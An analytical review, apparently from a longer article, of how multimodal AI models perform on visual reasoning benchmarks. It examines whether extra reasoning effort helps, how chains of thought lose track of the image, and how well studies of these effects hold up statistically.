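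Small differences in this table don't mean much. GPT-6 Astra at max scores 49.9% here, but it scored 53.6% over three attempts in the main results and 53.8% in the single run that Guo and colleagues used to compare judges. If repeating the same test can change the score by nearly four points, the 3.4-point gain from high to max could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 11-point gain from low to max.

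On retrodiction, which means inferring what happened from the traces it left, GPT-6 Astra scored 48% at medium reasoning effort, 64% at high, 50% at xhigh and 56% at max. Guo and colleagues emphasize the 14-point drop from high to xhigh as an example of more reasoning making a model worse.

There are 50 retrodiction tasks, so a 14-point drop is seven questions. Both runs used the same questions, which reduces the noise in the comparison. With separate random sets of 50 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, and a 14-point drop would be unremarkable. With shared questions, the noise depends on how many answers change when the model tries again. If about ten in fifty change by chance, a net loss of seven or more should occur about 2% of the time.

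This drop is the largest among the 66 steps from one effort setting to the next in the chart, so it is weaker evidence than it would be if retrodiction had been the only comparison. With a 2% chance of such a fall at each step, we should expect about one even if extra effort never did any harm. The 64% score also looks like a lucky run, since the model got 50% at low effort and between 48% and 56% at the other settings.

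Guo and colleagues also point out that accuracy often peaks below the highest effort setting. They drew twelve curves, one for each model in each domain, and the top setting was best in only five. This is weaker evidence of overthinking than it seems, because if effort made no difference, the top setting would be best in about three of the twelve by chance. Five is slightly more than that, which is consistent with a small benefit from effort and a lot of noise.

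Gemini 4 Neon, a newer model, also had mixed results. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that the model scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh on GDP.pdf, which it treats as a test of visual reasoning. The same increase in effort raised the model's score on the company's overall intelligence index by about a point. Extra reasoning may well have hurt on GDP.pdf, but anyone who looks for tests where a score fell will always find some.

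GPT-6 Astra gained more from seeing additional video frames than from extra reasoning. Guo and colleagues kept the model at maximum effort and varied the number of still frames it received from each video. Its accuracy on the video tasks rose by nearly 18 points, from 33.8% with 10 frames to 51.7% with up to 500. The other three models tested gained between 6 and 8.5 points, which is close to the margin of error. At least some failures on these tasks therefore occur because the model never received the relevant moment, which more reasoning could not recover.

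### Where the answers go wrong

Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 failed first attempts, from 24 of the models, by their main cause:

| Type of failure | Share (%) | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: misreading something visible | 53 | Misidentifying an object, person or role (20%) |
| Latent inference: missing or misreading something implied | 41 | Missing the decisive cue (21%) |
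| Reasoning: drawing the wrong conclusion from correct facts | 5 | Misjudging a line of sight (3%) |

Perception errors account for 66% of the failures on images. On videos, latent inference errors are more common, at 57%, and missed cues alone make up 28%.

The method can't establish that the models reason well but don't see well enough, although these figures seem to suggest it. Claude Opus 5 assigned the labels using the question, the reference answer and the model's final answer, without seeing the picture or the chain of thought. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to judge whether the letter T would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down from a shop sign. It answered yes, on the grounds that the two were vertically aligned, but the reference says that the T isn't directly above the stop sign. The model may have misread the depth of the scene immediately, or it may have read the depth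 correctly and then abandoned that reading over the next two thousand tokens. Both would produce the same final answer and therefore the same label.

This is a serious limitation for a study of overthinking. Whenever overthinking leads the model to replace a correct reading with a wrong one, the error would probably count as a perception failure, so the 5% is a poor guide to how much damage the reasoning does.

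The distinction between perception and latent inference is also unclear. A missed cue counts as latent inference, but many such cues are visible in the picture and the model didn't mention them. If all missed cues counted as perception, perception's share would rise from 53% to about 75%.

Models tend to fail in the same way on the same task. On tasks where five or more models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same cause. This suggests that models from different companies share a weakness, which fits the identical wrong answers in Elorian's examples. But the labeling could exaggerate the agreement. Claude Opus 5 labeled the causes, and it saw the same question and reference answer for every failure on a task, which may have led it to the same label regardless of what the model wrote.

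### Newer models and easier visual tests

Models released since the paper have changed the top score only slightly. Scale Labs, which runs the public leaderboard, ranks Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%. Its margin of error is 4.2 points, so its score is not statistically distinguishable from GPT-6 Astra's. The leaderboard's front page lists three models, which do not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon or Claude Fable 5.2.

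The same generation of models does far better on more ordinary visual questions. On Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.9% at low effort and 94.0% at high effort, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.3% at low effort. Typical questions ask how many appointment slots in a timetable start at or after eleven, or how many labeled pipes a worker must move to put them in order. The model must combine several facts, but most are visible and the last step is usually short. The answer is often a single number or a choice from a list, which makes a correct guess more likely than on HSS.

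Extra effort makes little difference on this benchmark either. Gemini 4 Neon used about 3,500 tokens per question at high effort and 1,700 at low. The accuracy percentages are consistent with a set of 151 questions, so the additional tokens produced fewer than two more correct answers. Accuracy was already above 90%, which left little room for improvement.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested how reliably 18 models answer even simpler questions. They used 544 elementary prompts, some with images and some without, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. The researchers then grouped the prompts into families of four close variants and required a model to be right consistently across a whole family. On that measure the top five averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026),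 in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in that study, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This agrees with the flat curves of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on HSS. The study also provides a better comparison, because Kelly and colleagues could compare perception with other skills in the same models.

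Some specialist tests remain difficult. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports a top score of 64%, by Gemini 4 Carbon, on 161 questions about scientific images. Here too, more work didn't reliably raise scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59%. High scores on ordinary visual tests therefore don't guarantee high scores on questions about scientific images or everyday scenes.

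### Whether unfamiliarity explains the low scores

Unlike the questions, the pictures and clips in HSS may be familiar to the models, since they come from Wikimedia Commons, Openverse and the Internet Archive. The painting with the traveler, for instance, is by Paul Bril, who died in 1626, and copies are easy to find online. This exposure is unlikely to explain the low scores, because having seen a picture before would probably help a model more often than mislead it.

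It is harder to say whether the models fail *because* the questions are unfamiliar. Judging depth in a flat photograph may be difficult for them even with a lot of practice. A fair test would pair a common type of question with a rare type about the same picture, using people's answers to match the two for difficulty. For Bril's painting, the questions might be which of the two figures is riding and where the one on foot came from. HSS can't provide this comparison because its reviewers removed questions that can be answered by looking carefully.

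Later scores may be a little more informative, though harder to trust. Scale Labs accepts a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, but this rule is difficult to enforce now that anyone can download the tasks. If developers train on similar questions and scores rise quickly, lack of practice was probably a large part of the problem. To rule out that the models had just learned this benchmark, researchers would also need to see gains on visual questions they hadn't been trained for.

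## What reasoning training carries over to unfamiliar questions

Reasoning training emphasizes mathematics and science, where long chains of thought often help. A geometry solution has many steps that depend on one another, and a model that rechecks its algebra can find and correct mistakes. If the training set contains little else, nothing discourages the model from reasoning this way everywhere. On the parking question, it would estimate some lengths, calculate with them and then check the calculation, even though the most likely mistake is in its estimate of the gap.

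### Where a written chain helps and where it hurts

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, tested 14 ordinary models and 8 reasoning models on 12 kinds of visual task. They had the ordinary models answer each question directly, and then again after writing out their reasoning. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Change with a chain of thought |
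|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Logic puzzles | +1.9 |
| Tests for hallucination | +1.1 |
| Reading text in images | +0.8 |
| Spatial reasoning | +0.6 |
| Mixed general questions | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic puzzles | +0.2 |
| Everyday knowledge | −3.3 |
| Visual grounding | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

In mathematics and science, most of the work after reading the figure is in text. When given several images, the models described each one and then compared the descriptions. Writing helps much less with visual grounding, where the model has to give the coordinates of a box around, say, a pink shirt, because discussing the shirt doesn't make the coordinates more exact. Reasoning made the models worse at the knowledge questions, which are the closest of the twelve to nuanced visual questions because they combine a picture with common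 sense.

Most of these tasks use 200 questions from a single dataset, so the results may not hold for other tests of the same skill. The counting questions, for instance, use computer-generated scenes. On VisReason's everyday puzzles, GPT-5-mini's counting score more than doubled from low to high effort.

### Reasoning models and their backbones

Jin and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with their backbones. Training made little measurable difference to the open models. Averaged over the twelve tasks, two gained slightly (VL-Rethinker-7B by 0.6 points and MM-Eureka-7B by 1.6) and three lost (MM-Eureka-32B by 0.1, VL-Rethinker-72B by 1.8 and QVQ-72B by 2.3). With a few hundred questions per task, chance alone could move such an average by about two points.

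The sixth, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, gained 6.3 points. It improved by 18.0 points in mathematics, 10.5 on knowledge questions and 8.5 in counting. The last two are among the tasks where prompting had lowered scores, so reasoning doesn't have to damage these skills. But the model lost 8.3 points on spatial reasoning. Google has not published its training data, so the causes of the gains and the loss are unknown.

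Jin and colleagues suggest that the open models gained so little because their training concentrated on mathematics. A second study complicates this explanation. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested eight reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on thirteen sets of multiple-choice questions about where things are and how they are arranged. They ran each model with its usual reasoning prompt and with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Average accuracy in percent was:

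| Model | Asked to reason | Not asked to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (backbone) | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Vision-G1 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| ThinkLite | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| GThinker | 62.5 | 39.4 |
| TreeVGR | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| ViGoRL | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| Vision-R1 | 58.9 | 59.6 |
| R1-Onevision | 46.9 | 47.8 |

Seven of the eight reasoning models scored below the 62.7% that the backbone reached without reasoning, although ThinkLite and GThinker fell short by less than 0.2 points. Six of the eight scored higher than the backbone did when it was prompted to reason. Training had made these models better at reasoning about space, but mostly by recovering the accuracy that the backbone lost when it reasoned.

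In the right-hand column, where the models were not asked to reason, five of the eight came within about half a point of the backbone. Their ability to read a scene was largely intact, and the chain of thought was lowering their scores. Vision-R1 and R1-Onevision stayed well below the backbone either way, so training probably damaged something more basic in them. GThinker's collapse is a separate problem, because the model wrote malformed reasoning even when asked for a direct answer.

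Too much mathematics in the training data can't fully explain these results. All the models except Vision-R1 had spatial questions in their training data, and ViGoRL and TreeVGR were trained specifically for spatial reasoning. Both still scored below the backbone, by 2.0 and 1.6 points respectively.

Kancheti and colleagues also compared the two kinds of prompt on eight models from three families, including the backbone. Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy in all eight. They report an average loss of 3 points, but the eight losses in their chart range from 0.6 to 4.5 points and average 2.3. Five OpenAI models showed almost no effect, with changes between −1.2 and +0.5 points.

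The paper suggests that shorter reasoning protects the OpenAI models, since GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote 3,600. That comparison is doubtful because, by default, the GPT-5 models also reason in text that users can't see. The 350 characters are probably only part of GPT-5-mini's reasoning, and the model probably still reasoned when the prompt didn't ask it to.

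### Answering questions about a gray rectangle

Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image with a plain gray one of the same size to test how much the models relied on the picture. Random guessing would score 38.8% on these questions, and the backbone scored 38.6%. Seven of the eight reasoning models scored between 41% and 45%. They had become somewhat better at the shortcut of picking likely answers from the wording alone. Vision-G1 had the highest score without images, at 44.5%. It beat the backbone by only 0.6 points with images, so better guessing could account for its whole lead.

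The option "Cannot determine from the image" was then added, and it was now always correct. The backbone chose it 76.4% of the time when answering directly but only 43.4% when asked to reason. The reasoning models chose it between 5.6% (GThinker) and 47.7% (VL-Rethinker) of the time. Asked whether a cave was above or below some trees, ViGoRL described a cave entrance at the bottom of the gray rectangle, gave coordinates for it, and answered "below".

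The low figures for the reasoning models may partly reflect a tendency to always choose a substantive answer, because training seldom rewards a model for declining to answer. This can't explain the backbone's 33-point drop, since only the prompt changed. Two models from other families also dropped, LLaVA-v1.6 by 53 points and InternVL3 by 17.5. Writing a chain of thought seems to be enough to produce the effect. Once a model has described a cave in writing, it can reason from that description, even if the description is based on what caves are usually like.

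A blank picture is an extreme test because a real photograph would offer some evidence against an invented cave. Jin and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary use, covering only the crucial part of each image with a mosaic. The reasoning models' responses expressed more doubt about what the images showed, but the models still rarely declined to answer.

### What a broader mix of training questions changes

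Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, provide the best evidence on training data, because they published everything they used. They note that earlier open projects concentrated on visual mathematics. Their own set has 600,000 questions divided equally among six categories. Three models with the same backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, can be compared on their tests, with accuracy in percent:

| Category | Backbone | OpenMMReasoner (mainly mathematics) | Vero (six categories) |
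|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 41.0 | 52.0 | 46.4 |
| Charts and text | 57.6 | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| Space and action | 55.1 | 56.3 | 59.5 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 49.5 | 49.4 | 52.8 |
| Locating, counting and searching | 51.1 | 46.0 | 57.1 |
| Captions and following instructions | 64.8 | 47.8 | 72.1 |

OpenMMReasoner gained 11 points in mathematics and science but lost 5 in locating, counting and searching. Much of the loss came from locating, while counting hardly changed. On a test of finding buttons and other items on a screen, its score fell from 85.6% to 63.5%. The training data may not be the only cause, because OpenMMReasoner also learned to imitate 874,000 solutions from a stronger model before its reinforcement learning. Sarch and colleagues therefore ran reinforcement learning with identical settings on their own data set and three earlier ones. The model trained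 on their set scored highest in five of the six categories and was within two points of the best in the sixth, mathematics and science.

Training models on one category of question at a time changed their style of reasoning. Mathematics and science made the models backtrack more, while grounding tasks suppressed backtracking in favor of a directed search of the image. Neither the styles nor the gains transferred well to other categories. This directly supports the idea that a model's way of reasoning comes from the questions it was trained on.

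Broad training still did little for unfamiliar spatial questions. Vero gained 4.4 points in the "space and action" category, but almost all of that came from one of the category's five benchmarks, GameQA, where it gained 19.2 points. It gained an average of 0.7 points on the other four. GameQA is also one of Vero's training datasets, so even this model improved mainly on a type of spatial question it had practiced.

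### Puzzles on which thinking helps

The strongest evidence that reasoning can help on unfamiliar visual questions comes from a benchmark that avoids words almost entirely. In *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025), a model chooses which of four pictures completes a scene or a three-by-three grid. In a simple grid, each row might contain objects of a single color. Harder grids combine rules about color, number, orientation and type of object. Guessing scores 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent with thinking switched off and then on:

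| Model | Completing a scene | One-attribute rules | Several attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.2 → 28.2 | 24.1 → 37.2 | 23.5 → 26.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 23.9 → 29.2 | 26.7 → 39.2 | 25.2 → 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23.6 → 31.2 | 28.3 → 46.8 | 24.0 → 31.4 |
| GPT-5 (low → high effort) | 31.4 → 32.6 | 47.0 → 49.8 | 32.9 → 34.4 |

Without thinking, the open models scored close to chance. With thinking on, Qwen3-VL-30B gained 18.5 points on one-attribute rules, far more than chance would explain. These puzzles resemble mathematics in that the model must find a rule, apply it and compare the result with the options. They also depend on attributes that are easy to put into words. With thinking on, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 88% when every row had one color and 23% when every row had one orientation. In a separate test, GPT-5 named an object's color correctly 97.6% of the time but its orientation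 only 49.6%. A chain of thought can help a model apply a rule to attributes it has read correctly, but it does little when the model can't read them.

Training on examples of the scene-completion tasks helped more than thinking did. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5-VL model on 100,000 examples of each type, and its accuracy rose from 24.5% to 43.7%. Lack of practice was evidently part of the problem, but people scored about 90%, so most of the gap between the model and people remained.

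Results on *VisualPuzzles* are more mixed. Song, Ou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,168 puzzles, many from the Chinese civil service examination, that need almost no specialist knowledge. The median person scored 75%. OpenAI's o1 scored 51.8% and GPT-4o 41.3%, although o1 may differ from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.3% without its thinking mode and 48.2% with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 45.0% to 42.2% with thinking, gaining 11 points on analogies but losing 8 or more on deductive and algorithmic puzzles. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

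The reasoning chains suggest why the extra text helped so little. Claude tried alternatives and rechecked its work more often on these puzzles than on MMMU, a test of university subjects. Both habits were associated with correct answers on MMMU but had no clear relationship with accuracy on the puzzles. In one puzzle, Claude had to find the picture that showed two chairs at the same angle as a given pair. It misjudged the angle, so considering more options couldn't help. Every option seemed to fit, and Claude chose the "cleanest profile view", which was wrong.

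### Why chains grow on unfamiliar questions

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes to separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity on chain length. For each maze, the model learned to write out every step of A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the route. The number of steps A* needs measures a maze's difficulty exactly.

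On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a valid route 80% of the time, and its chains were roughly as long as the true search. On mazes with a different structure, the relationship between chain length and difficulty weakened or disappeared. The model solved only 5 of 100 empty grids, where it just had to move from one cell to another, and on some it kept writing until it hit the 32,000-token limit.

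Palod and colleagues found that chain length stopped tracking difficulty on unfamiliar mazes. They conclude that length depends on a problem's distance from the training data, which goes slightly beyond their results because they didn't measure that distance for each maze or show that chains grow steadily with it. Their model also learned only by imitation, without the reinforcement learning that reasoning models receive.

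Another controlled study found that unfamiliar problems can make reasoning chains too short as well as too long. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models to transform strings of letters, for example by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Models trained on four-letter strings kept their chains at the length they had learned, adding tokens for shorter strings and removing them for longer ones. The models solved every familiar problem but almost none that combined familiar operations in a new way. In some of these, every reasoning step was correct but the answer was wrong.

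Together, the two studies suggest that a model given an unfamiliar question produces the kind of reasoning chain it was trained on. A model trained on long mathematical solutions would then produce a long chain even for a question people answer at a glance. Neither study used images, and Zhao and colleagues list multimodal reasoning among the things they did not model. The closest evidence with images comes from Sarch and colleagues, who found that training on mathematics increases backtracking.

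Larger models adjust how much they reason to the difficulty of the question, so habit isn't the only influence. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) notes that text models often write much more on harder problems, but sometimes write thousands of needless tokens on easy ones. Wick's letter searches showed a similar adjustment with images. How much accuracy drops on unusually long chains also varies between models. On a set of text mathematics problems, *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% on medium-length chains to 44% on the longest tenth. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy on the longest tenth was only a few points below the peak.

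Some of what models learn from text seems to carry over to new problems. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) finds that text models transfer a general strategy for structuring a problem, but need practice in each domain to carry out the steps. For the parking question, the steps include judging the width of a gap from a photograph, which mathematical text doesn't teach. When Malagurski Törtei and colleagues described their one-attribute grids in words, GPT-5 scored 85%, compared with about 50% from the pictures. Jin and colleagues also found a gap, of about 20 points, between sub-questions that needed only text and those that needed the image.

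Reading the image more accurately may still not be enough to answer correctly. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) separates errors on geometry problems into failures to read the figure, failures to reason, and errors that neither explains. Reinforcement learning barely reduced this third group, which may include failures to combine what the model has seen with what it has worked out.

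### Which reasoning habits training strengthens

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked at what the extra text contains. They collected 15,282 answers from 15 open models, about half of which took images, and had GPT-4o label each answer for nine behaviors. Reasoning training strongly increased three of them: self-correction, hypothesis testing and expressing uncertainty. Reasoning models corrected themselves in 21% to 55% of answers, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3% to 15% for ordinary models.

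For each behavior, the researchers calculated its "lift":

Lift = P(correct | behavior present) − P(correct | behavior absent).

Among models that take images, self-correction had a lift of 20 points, hypothesis testing had a lift of 1, and expressing uncertainty had a lift of −16. Matching confidence to the strength of the reasoning had a lift of 72, but reasoning training hardly increased this behavior. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training strengthens the wrong habits.

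The figure of 72 is probably inflated. GPT-4o had the correct answer while labeling, and a judge given the correct answer will tend to rate the reasoning behind a wrong answer as weak and any confidence in it as misplaced. The label may therefore partly reflect whether the answer was right.

Question difficulty distorts the other figures too, so the researchers also compared several answers to the same question. For reasoning models that take images, the penalty for expressing uncertainty shrank from 16 points to under 2, indistinguishable from zero. Doubt seems to be a sign of a hard question and to have little effect by itself. Self-correction kept an advantage of 15 points, close to the 19 for well-matched confidence. So at least one habit that training strengthens is associated with better answers, although the comparison can't show that it causes them.

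Self-correction matters most after a model has made a mistake. On *VisualPuzzles*, reasoning models reached the right answer in 23.0% of the cases where GPT-4o found a fault in their reasoning, compared with 8.4% for ordinary models. The benefit may shrink as models improve. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with figures, the smallest Qwen3-VL reasoning model beat its ordinary counterpart by 18.3 points. The lead was only 1.7 points at 32 billion parameters, even though the reasoning model corrected itself in 61% of its answers and the ordinary one in 11%.

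## How the model loses track of the image while it reasons

A model can correct a misreading only by looking at the image again, and one that writes "let me check the picture" may not do so. Tian and colleagues use the term "visual forgetting" for a model relying less on the image as its chain of thought grows. There is good evidence that visual forgetting happens, but it probably explains only a minority of wrong answers.

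### From a misreading to a wrong answer

If the model misjudges the gap in the parking question, it can base all its later reasoning, including a recheck, on its own text instead of the picture. Its answer can then be wrong even if its logic is sound.

The attention mechanism may make this more likely as the chain grows. For each new token, the model spreads a total weight of 1 over everything in its context. The image's share at step *t* is

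S(*t*) = Σ A(*t*, *v*), summed over all visual tokens *v*,

where A(*t*, *v*) is the weight on visual token *v*. Suppose the picture takes 1,024 tokens, the question takes 40, and the model spreads its weight evenly. The image's share is 1,024/1,064, or 96%, at the start. After 2,896 tokens of reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's average on HSS, it is 1,024/3,960, or 26%. Real models don't spread their weight evenly, and Tian and colleagues typically saw shares between 0 and 0.3. But the text competing with the image still grows with every word.

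Tian and colleagues tracked this share in Vision-R1 on one randomly chosen MathVerse problem. Averaged over the model's layers, it became negligible within about 250 tokens. They suggest this happens because training data for reasoning relies heavily on text, and because learning to predict the next token encourages a model to stay consistent with what it has already written.

### Why attention weights are weak evidence

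The even-spread example shows that the image's share would fall even if the model treated images and text alike. The fall can also be harmless, because once the model has correctly written that the gap is longer than the vehicle, later steps can take that fact from the text. An average over all layers could also hide a few places where the model still retrieves what it needs from the image.

Tian and colleagues also tried rewarding a model during training for attending to the image. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 51.8%, compared with 51.6% after ordinary training, so rewarding attention evidently doesn't teach a model to use what it attends to.

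A better test is to ask the model about the picture while it reasons. Tian and colleagues interrupted the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the backbone of their own model, at various points and asked it whether a short claim about the image was true, such as "thick gray clouds fill the sky." Half the claims were true. The model's accuracy declined as the reasoning went on and eventually approached the 50% expected from guessing.

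This evidence is more convincing than the attention curves, but the model must interrupt a half-finished solution to judge an unrelated claim, and a long solution might make that switch harder for reasons that have nothing to do with the image. Asking the model about facts in a written passage at the same points would show how much of the decline is specific to pictures.

### Perception errors that stopping earlier would fix

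Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 classify Vision-R1's wrong answers using the image, the question, the correct answer and the full chain of thought. These labels are more informative than the HSS labels, where the judge saw neither the image nor the chain of thought. Perception errors made up 55.23% of the failures and logical errors 33.05%. Most of the rest were gaps in knowledge.

People also checked 500 of the failures and found more than one type of error in fewer than 20. So when the model misread the image, its later logic was usually valid, as in the parking example.

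The researchers then looked for perception errors that the model could have avoided by answering sooner. They report that 32.35% were recoverable, meaning that the model gave the correct answer at one or more earlier cuts. That is about 18% of all failures. The 32.35% figure does not quite match the paper's introduction, which states that most perception errors are recoverable. The introduction would be correct if 32.35% were a share of all failures, since it would then equal 59% of perception errors.

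On either interpretation, the figure includes some lucky guesses, because one correct answer at any cut is enough for an error to count as recoverable. For many other perception errors, about two thirds on the first interpretation, the model never answered correctly at any cut, so there is no sign that it ever read the image correctly. Recoverable errors were more common on MMStar and HallusionBench, which have more complex images, than on the geometry diagrams of MathVerse.

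### Hallucination and chain length

If longer reasoning makes a model lose track of the image, then making the same model write more should make it hallucinate more, that is, describe things the image doesn't show. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this. They first compared eight reasoning models with their Qwen2.5-VL backbones on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination, and the reasoning models hallucinated more than the backbones.

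They then controlled the length of the reasoning in three ways. They capped the number of tokens, they added the word "Wait" when a model paused so that it would continue, and they steered the model's internal state. For the steering, they collected long and short chains and averaged the model's internal vectors over each group. The difference between the two averages at layer ℓ gives a direction,

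*d*ℓ = S_long,ℓ − S_short,ℓ,

and they added α*d*ℓ to the model's state at every layer as it wrote. A positive α lengthens the reasoning and a negative α shortens it. They varied α between −0.15 and 0.15.

Accuracy on the perception tests generally rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer, so hallucinations became rarer and then more common. Mathematics tasks benefited from longer chains than perception tasks did. An empty chain of thought gave worse results than normal reasoning on both kinds of task, so some reasoning seems to help these models perceive.

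The steering results may reflect more than chain length. The long and short chains came from different questions, and the questions behind the long ones were probably harder, so the direction may also encode doubt or difficulty. Pushing a model's internal state far enough either way could also damage it, and that alone would put the best accuracy somewhere in the middle. Liu and colleagues saw the same overall trend with their other two methods, which makes these problems less of a concern. The chains were also short. On the perception half of Liu and colleagues' own benchmark, the models averaged between 90 and 188 tokens, far below the averages of the commercial models on HSS.

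Liu and colleagues summarize the trade-off in a measure called RH-AUC, for the area under a curve of reasoning against hallucination. For each reasoning length, they record a model's accuracy on reasoning tasks, R, and on perception tasks, P, where a high P means few hallucinations. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the points by R, and add up the area under the line that joins them:

RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Pᵢ₊₁ + Pᵢ) / 2.

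For example, suppose a model has these results at three lengths:

| Length | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Perception accuracy (%) | Rescaled R | Rescaled P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 50 | 64 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Long | 52 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

The area between the short and medium points is 0.83 × 1.5 / 2, or about 0.63, and the area between the medium and long points is about 0.08, so RH-AUC is about 0.71. A high score means perception stays accurate at the lengths where the model reasons best.

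The rescaling can hide how much damage longer reasoning does. If perception accuracy in the example had been 60.0%, 60.4% and 59.6%, the rescaled values and the score would be the same, even though accuracy would have varied by less than a point. This assumes that Liu and colleagues rescale each model against its own best and worst results, as their scores suggest. LLM-R1-3B and R1-OneVision-7B both score 0.46, although the larger model is seven points more accurate on perception. ThinkLite-VL-7B has the highest perception accuracy of the nine models, at 63.3%, but its RH-AUC is only 0.52, compared with 0.63 for Ocean-R1-7B. The accuracies are therefore also useful for choosing a model.

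### Showing the image again

Tian and colleagues tested visual forgetting more directly with two changes to the reasoning process. In visual replay, they gave the model the image again at four roughly even intervals, using a lower resolution to save space. For the focus prompt, they inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back" at similar points in the model's own text. Both caused an immediate jump in attention to the image.

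Replay ended about 1.5 points above ordinary reasoning. Their results for two models on the same four benchmarks (WeMath, Geometry3k, MMStar and HallusionBench) give these average accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Focus prompt | Visual replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| Vision-R1 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 51.7 |

These results are stronger evidence than the attention curves because the researchers intervened and accuracy improved. But replay delivers the image in a new user message, whereas the focus prompt is part of the model's own text, so some of replay's extra gain may come from the interruption rather than the image. A user message with no image would be a useful control.

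Tian and colleagues call visual forgetting "the fundamental cause" that keeps reasoning from reaching its full potential. That is too strong given the gains from replay, which on MMStar were 3.2 points for VLAA-Thinker and only 0.7 for Vision-R1. Caldarella and colleagues gained about ten points on the same benchmark by stopping the reasoning at the best point, though they tested other models and used the correct answers to choose that point. Replay at full resolution might do better, or most of the lost answers may have little to do with the image.

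### Whether models look again when they write that they will

Reasoning models often write that they are checking the image. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They made 800 pairs of pictures that look alike but give different answers to the same question, drawn from tests of mathematics and university subjects. A model first solves the problem with one picture. The researchers then add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its text, replace the picture with its partner, and let the model continue. If the model does check the image, it should detect that its earlier reasoning doesn't match and give the answer for the new picture.

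Most of the time, the models didn't notice. The table compares accuracy on normal questions with accuracy after the swap, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 → 46.6 | 76.0 → 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 → 61.8 | 84.9 → 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1 → 61.3 | 88.8 → 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3 → 29.0 | 79.9 → 19.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 48.4 → 21.4 | 69.8 → 27.4 |

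All 15 models lost accuracy, and each reasoning model lost more than its ordinary counterpart. Shi and colleagues describe reasoning models as nearly three times as vulnerable, but this is true only of the three larger Qwen3-VL models. The other reasoning models lost between 1.1 and 1.8 times as much as their ordinary counterparts. Greater size didn't reduce the loss among the Qwen3-VL models.

The replacement pictures weren't much harder, since each model's scores on the two sets differed by at most 6.3 points when it saw them separately. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which set the normal scores come from. If the largest Qwen model's 88.8% is for the original pictures, then it scored 84.4% on the replacements, and the swap lowered its score by about 50 points instead of 55.

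The inserted sentence didn't cause the failure. Ten different wordings gave similar results, and so did swapping the image at a point where a reasoning model had written such a sentence itself.

When the user asked them to look again in a separate message, the largest reasoning model recovered from 34.1% to 85.4%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning version from 36.6% to 67.5%. The models could still read the new picture with all the old reasoning in their context, but they didn't do so on their own. This fits the results of Tian and colleagues, whose focus prompts were part of the model's own text and helped less than replay.

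Images don't normally change during a conversation, as they do in this test, so it is usually reasonable for a model to rely on what it wrote earlier about the image. The closest ordinary equivalent is a reasoning chain that badly misreads the image from the start. The test suggests that a model in that position will rarely correct the error by "checking", even if checking helps it find other kinds of mistake.

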